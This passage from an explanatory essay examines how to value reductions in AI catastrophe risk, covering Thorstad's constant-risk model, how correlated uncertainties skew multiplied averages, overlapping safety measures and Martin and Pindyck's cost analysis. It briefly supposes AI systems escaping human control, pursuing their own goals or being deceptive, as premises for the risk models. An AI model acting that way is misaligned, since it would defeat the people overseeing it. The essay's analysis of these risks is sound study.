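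AI might instead pose a recurring risk, for example because each new generation of systems could escape human control. Suppose powerful AI creates a 1% chance of catastrophe every year after it arrives. The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is about 50.5% if it arrives in 2030 and about 45.3% if it arrives in 2040. The delay lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points only because the count stops in 2100. Unless somebody lowers the yearly 1%, a catastrophe will almost certainly happen eventually in either case.

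David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, makes a related argument in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value *v*, and each century carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

If existential risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1% per century.

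Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and don't change any later risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Reaching the end of it is worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself and everything that might follow. The value of the reduction is therefore

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk means there is more to avert now but also a shorter future to save, and these two effects cancel out.

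A survival calculation leads to the same conclusion. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity has a 10.7% chance of surviving the next ten. Eliminating this century's risk entirely raises that to only 13.4%, because the risk in the other nine centuries is unchanged.

Even a lasting reduction in risk may be worth less than it seems. On Thorstad's figures, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45 centuries. He concludes that people who think existential risk is very high have less reason than they suppose to consider reducing it astronomically valuable, though it may still be worth doing.

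The usual reply is that the "time of perils" may be short, because humanity might learn to control its new technologies or spread beyond Earth. Thorstad accepts that a short time of perils would support the claim that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable, and calls this the most plausible way to defend that claim. The table gives the value of halving a 20% risk this century if the risk later falls to 0.1%.

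| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Value of halving this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 centuries |
| 2 | 80 centuries |
| 10 | 14 centuries |
| 20 | 2 centuries |
| No end | Half a century |

Thorstad thinks the evidence for a short dangerous period is weak. McAleese's model assumes a strong version of this idea, in which an aligned superintelligence would remove nearly all later risk. If McAleese is right, making the transition safely could be worth far more than Thorstad's simple model implies. Readers questioned his assumption, partly because there could be a war against the system, and their doubts also apply to the value of a safe transition.

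Thorstad's argument matters much less for people alive today. If Bostrom's long-lived survivors faced a 20% risk of extinction in every century after a successful launch, their life expectancy would fall from 1,400 years to about 340. That is still much longer than the 40 years they would otherwise expect, so the best delay would change little. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 50% and safety work removing 10% of the remaining risk each year, it would rise from 9.4 to 10.3 years.

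## Combining uncertain estimates

Most of the calculations so far multiply a single baseline risk by a single reducible share, but both are uncertain. Multiplying the average baseline by the average share gives the average risk averted only if the two are uncorrelated, and there are good reasons to think they aren't.

### Why multiplying averages goes wrong

Suppose it is equally likely that AI is easy or hard to make safe, and that some measure works much better if it is easy. (All the numbers are invented.)

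| | Baseline risk | Reducible share | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy world | 5% | 80% | 4 points |
| Hard world | 45% | 10% | 4.5 points |
| Average | 25% | 45% | 4.25 points |

Multiplying the average baseline by the average share gives 25% × 45%, or 11.25 percentage points. The true expected reduction is 4.25 points, because the measure works well only when the baseline risk is low.

The general formula, with *p* for the baseline and *f* for the share, is

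E[*pf*] = E[*p*]E[*f*] + Cov(*p*, *f*)

E means the average over all the possibilities. Cov is the covariance, which is the average product of the two numbers' differences from their own averages. It is negative if one number tends to be high when the other is low. In the easy world, the baseline is 20 points below its average and the share is 35 points above. In the hard world, the signs are reversed. The product is −0.20 × 0.35 in both worlds, so the covariance is −7 percentage points, and 11.25 − 7 = 4.25.

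Nine tenths of the catastrophes happen in the hard world, so the 10% share should get nine times the weight of the 80% share. Someone who uses the 25% baseline should therefore multiply it by 17%, not 45%. Researchers could ask survey respondents for this weighted share directly: "If AI causes a catastrophe without this measure, how likely is it that the measure would have prevented it?"

A puzzle in a box shows how large the error can get. finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, imagines a coin toss between a puzzle that pays $1,000 but is almost impossible to solve in an hour and one that pays $1 and is trivially easy. The average prize is $500.50 and the average chance of success is about half, so multiplying them suggests that an hour's work is worth about $250. It is actually worth less than $1. (The post itself prints $5000.5 and $2500, apparently by mistake.)

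Jones drew his baselines and shares independently, so their covariance is zero and the average reducible risk is 0.5 percentage points. If his highest baselines had always been paired with his lowest shares, the average would have been 0.33 percentage points.

### Difficulty as a common cause

The most likely reason for a negative correlation between baseline risk and the share that can be reduced is that both depend on how hard alignment is. If alignment is hard, developers are more likely to fail, and a given amount of extra research is less likely to prevent that failure.

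The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* provides a simple way to model this. It assumes that a problem has a threshold: spending that much effort solves it completely, and spending less achieves nothing. Nobody knows where the threshold is, even to the nearest factor of ten. If it lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, and each doubling of effort in that range is equally likely to reach it, the chance that *z* units of effort will be enough is

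log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

To apply this to AI, suppose that the world will put 10,000 researcher-years into alignment before dangerous systems arrive, and that a catastrophe follows if alignment is still unsolved by then. A new programme would double the effort to 20,000.

| Range of possible difficulty, in researcher-years | Baseline risk | Risk with the programme | Reduction | Share removed |
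|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100,000 | 25% | 17.5% | 7.5 points | 30% |
| 1,000 to 10 million | 75% | 67.5% | 7.5 points | 10% |

The baseline is three times as high in the second row and the share is a third as large, so the reduction is 7.5 points in both rows. If the two ranges are equally likely, multiplying the average baseline by the average share gives 10 points instead of 7.5.

The formula assumes that alignment can be solved. If it might not be, the baseline should be higher and the programme's share lower. For example, an even chance that no amount of research would be enough raises the baseline in the first row from 25% to 62.5% and lowers the share from 30% to 6%.

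Using a single best guess for the difficulty can be badly wrong in either direction. If everyone assumed that alignment needed exactly 15,000 researcher-years, the programme would appear to remove all the risk. finm worries about this mistake and recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that your work probably won't make the difference and doing it anyway if a small chance is worth the effort. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the Global Priorities Project's article, replied that a best guess can also make work look worthless when it isn't. The programme would seem to achieve nothing if everyone assumed exactly 100,000 researcher-years, even though that is the midpoint (on a logarithmic scale) of the range in the second row.

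The threshold is a strong simplification, because a partial solution to alignment might prevent some catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that extra work often makes a solution arrive sooner rather than determining whether anyone ever finds one. But a solution that arrives after an AI catastrophe is no help, so the deadline in the example seems reasonable.

New evidence can also change both estimates together. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who divides limited effort between thinking of new approaches and pursuing existing ones. In this model, a failure could mean that the idea was bad or that the problem is hard. Suppose researchers try a safety technique that has a 60% chance of working in the easy world and a 10% chance in the hard one. If it fails, the probability of the hard world rises from 50% to 69%. The average baseline risk then rises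 from 25% to 33%, and the average share that the other measure can reduce falls from 45% to 32%. The expected reduction from that measure rises only from 4.25 to 4.35 percentage points.

There is a little evidence that people's estimates of baseline risk and of the reducible share are negatively correlated. Among four of the respondents to Bensinger's survey, the two with the lowest baselines (30%) implied the largest reducible shares, and the one with the highest (90%) implied the smallest. Multiplying their average baseline by their average share gives a reduction of 24 percentage points, but the average of the reductions they implied was 20.

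Four people are too few to establish a pattern, and part of this one may be an artefact of how the share is calculated. The share is the reduction divided by the baseline, so anyone who accidentally overstated the baseline would get a lower share. A larger survey could reduce this problem by asking for the share separately.

### A risk that is settled but unknown

Two people can agree that the risk is 50% and still disagree about whether anyone can change it. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* illustrates this with a city council vote. In one case, the outcome is open and depends on many small influences. In the other, the mayor has probably already decided and most of the council will follow, but an outsider doesn't know which side the mayor is on. The outsider should give even odds in both cases, although lobbying the members is likely to achieve more in the first.

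The same could be true of AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is so easy that developers will succeed whatever happens, and a 50% chance that it is impossible. The baseline risk is then 50%, and the reducible share for alignment research is zero, though halting development could still remove some of the risk. A probability near one half is therefore poor evidence that extra effort could change the outcome.

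### When the correlation is positive

Risk may also be high because companies skip cheap, effective precautions, and lower if they have already taken them. In that case, requiring those precautions would work best where the risk is highest.

Now suppose the shares are swapped, so that the measure removes 80% of the 45% risk in the careless world and 10% of the 5% risk in the careful one. The average baseline is still 25% and the average share is still 45%, but the expected reduction is now 18.25 percentage points, more than four times the reduction in the first example. Someone who knew only the two averages couldn't tell which case applied.

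Neglect makes a precaution more valuable, but it often also makes people less willing to adopt it. If the careful world would certainly adopt the measure but the careless one had only a one-in-four chance of doing so, the expected reduction would fall from 18.25 points to 4.75.

The sign of the covariance therefore probably depends on the measure used to reduce risk. It should be negative for technical research, where differences in difficulty seem likely to matter most, but it could easily be positive for enforcing precautions that developers already know how to take. Greenblatt's five plans fit the positive case better, since he estimates a high risk under Plan E largely because almost nobody is trying.

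### Measures that overlap

Adding up the effects of several measures requires knowing how much the catastrophes they prevent overlap. Suppose two measures would each halve a 10% risk if used alone.

| Relation between the measures | First measure averts | Second measure adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stop different failures | 5 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| They act independently | 5 points | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |
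| They stop the same failures | 5 points | 0 points | 5 points |

The measures might stop different failures if half the risk came from people misusing AI, half came from AI systems pursuing their own goals, and each measure eliminated one of these. A case in which two laboratories developed the same test for deceptive systems would be closer to the bottom row. The combined share is always the sum of the two shares minus the share of catastrophes that each measure would have prevented even without the other.

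The middle row is the usual default, but it is correct only if one measure's failure is no evidence about whether the other will fail. That is doubtful if both depend on how hard alignment is. If two copies of the measure from the easy and hard worlds each avert 4.25 points alone and act independently within each world, together they avert 6.7 points. Treating them as independent measures that each remove 17% of a 25% risk gives 7.8 points, which is too high because both tend to fail in the hard world.

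Two measures can also avert more risk together than the sum of what each would avert alone. A test that detects dangerous systems may avert no risk unless a regulator has the power to block them, and the regulator may avert none without the test, but together they might avert 5 percentage points.

Overlap makes it hard to divide the credit. If two funders each pay for one of the independent measures, each can correctly say that its measure alone would have averted 5 points. Their claims total 10 points, but the two measures together avert only 7.5. If each funder instead claims only the 2.5 points that its measure adds to the other, the claims total 5.

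### Why expensive projects can't be judged one at a time

Even measures against separate dangers can affect each other's value if they cost enough. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) give an example with two disasters that will each halve people's consumption at a known future date. People would give up 40% of their consumption to avert one disaster but only 60%, not 80%, to avert both.

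If averting each disaster costs 35% of consumption, people should pay to avert only one, even though each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Averting one disaster is worth 40% of consumption and averting both is worth 60%, so the second project is worth another 20 points out of the 60 that remain. That is a third of what people have left, slightly less than the 35% it costs.

Martin and Pindyck summarise their rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". They convert each project's benefit (*B*) and cost (*K*) from money into well-being, then choose the set of projects with the highest value of

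(1 + sum of the *B*s) / (product of the (1 + *K*)s)

One of their examples has three disasters, A, B and C. Averting A is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it. Averting either B or C is worth three eighths of consumption and costs a fifth.

| Disasters averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| B only | 1.28 |
| A only | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| A and B | 1.39 |
| B and C | 1.41 |

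A is the best single project. But a government that started with A and added projects as long as the score rose would stop at A and B, and miss the better combination of B and C.

The best set of dangers to avert also depends on how risk-averse people are. Using rough figures for seven dangers, Martin and Pindyck find that a moderately risk-averse society should avert five of them and leave out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. A more risk-averse society should avert the climate catastrophe but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. AI isn't among the seven, and Martin and Pindyck describe their figures as speculative.

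These effects matter only if the costs are a noticeable part of the economy. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme comes to about 0.13% of US GDP a year, which is small enough for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but Jones's 15.8% is too large. If AI and engineered pandemics each seemed to justify spending 15% of GDP on its own, it wouldn't follow that a country should spend 30% on the two together. Many small projects can together have the same effect. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting any one of many small disasters is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, yet people should avert only 17 of them.

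Their model needs care when applied to extinction. In the two-disaster example, people would pay 33% of consumption to avert a disaster if it were the only one, and 40% if the other were also coming, because the other would make them poorer and so they would value what remains more highly. That reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to be poorer. A second extinction risk makes averting the first less valuable, as in Thorstad's model, because it shortens the future that would be saved.

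*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) extends the analysis to disasters that kill people. It discusses the "dead anyway" effect, in which people who are likely to die have less reason to save their money and so will pay more for a given reduction in risk. If money is worth nothing to the dead, someone facing a 45% risk of death would pay about 1.7 times as much to remove one percentage point of risk as someone facing a 5% risk. A high baseline can therefore raise what people would pay for each point, separately from its effect on how many points a measure removes. The "dead anyway" effect is tiny at the superforecasters' baseline.

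### Combining the survey baselines with possible shares

The baselines in this table come from surveys and forecasts. The shares of 10%, 50% and 90% are only illustrations, and the results are in percentage points.

| Baseline risk | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024, mean: 18.3% | 1.8 | 9.2 | 16.5 |
| AI researchers, 2024, median: 10% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
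| Tournament AI experts, 2022, median: 3% | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Superforecasters, 2022, median: 0.38% | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the questions covered different outcomes and periods.

In the table, the reduction varies more with the baseline risk than with the share averted. It grows 48-fold from the bottom row to the top and 9-fold from the left column to the right. Removing 90% of the risk estimated by superforecasters would reduce risk by less than removing 10% of the risk estimated by the median researcher.

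For an extra billion dollars of spending, the share of risk averted is probably more uncertain than the baseline risk. Greaves and MacAskill's 1% share is a thousand times the share implied by Jones's equation. A donor would therefore learn more from good evidence about the share than from another survey of the baseline, even one that settled the dispute between researchers and superforecasters.

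Correlation also affects the size of the disagreement. If people who think the risk is high also think it is hard to reduce, the fairest comparison may be between the top left of the table (1.8 points) and the bottom right (0.34 points), which differ by a factor of about 5. But some sceptics give low baselines because they expect society to adopt the easy safeguards anyway, which could leave only the risks that are hardest to remove. In that case, the comparison would be between the top right and bottom left, which differ by a factor of more than 400.

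The same reasoning applies to one person's uncertainty. Someone who could be wrong by a factor of three about the baseline, and independently by a factor of three about the share, will typically be wrong about the product by a factor of about 4.7, not 9, because the two errors sometimes cancel. If the errors have a common cause, they can cancel almost completely. In the easy and hard worlds, the baselines differ by a factor of 9 and the shares by a factor of 8, but the reductions are 4 and 4.5 percentage points. A person can therefore be fairly sure how much a particular measure would help while being very unsure how dangerous AI is.

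### Ranking measures and setting budgets

If two measures each remove a fixed share of the risk, disagreement about the baseline risk doesn't affect which is better. A measure that removes 20% of the risk beats an equally expensive one that removes 10%, whether the risk is 0.38% or 18.3%.

The baseline does affect how much either is worth. To be as cost-effective as malaria nets, a measure must reduce risk by about 0.31 basis points per billion dollars. By that standard, removing 1% of the risk would be worth $1.2 billion at the superforecasters' median and up to about $59 billion at the researchers' mean, if all of the risk in the researchers' estimate were extinction risk.

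People who disagree about the baseline risk because they disagree about its causes may also rank interventions differently. Suppose technical research removes 80% of the risk in the easy world and 10% in the hard one, as before, while an international limit on AI development removes 30% in both. Technical research then ranks first in the easy world but second in the hard one.

| | Technical research | International limit |
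|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the easy world | 4 points | 1.5 points |
| Reduction in the hard world | 4.5 points | 13.5 points |
| Product of the averages | 11.25 points | 7.5 points |
| True expected reduction | 4.25 points | 7.5 points |

The limit averts more risk than the research, although multiplying the averages makes the research look better. Someone sure that alignment is easy should still prefer the research. If people could choose only one, first finding out whether alignment is easy or hard would raise the expected reduction from 7.5 points to 8.75, because they could choose the research if it is easy and the limit if it is hard.

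People who can't tell how hard alignment will be may want some research suited to each possibility. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes a range of research intended to cover everything from easy to extremely difficult scenarios. This is sensible if the projects don't undermine one another, but some might. Studying the most advanced systems requires somebody to build them, which could be harmless if alignment is easy but dangerous if it is hard. In the hard case, the share of risk that such a project averts might be negative, meaning that the project increases risk.

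Side effects of a fixed size can also change the ranking. Suppose a delay removes 40% of the risk from AI but adds 0.1 percentage points of risk from other dangers. With a baseline of 10%, the delay lowers the total risk by 3.9 points. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it lowers the total by only about 0.05 points, and at the 0.12% given by the median sceptic in 2023, it raises the total risk. A research grant that removed 1% of the risk from AI, with no side effects, would be better than the delay by that sceptic's estimate but far worse by the median researcher's.
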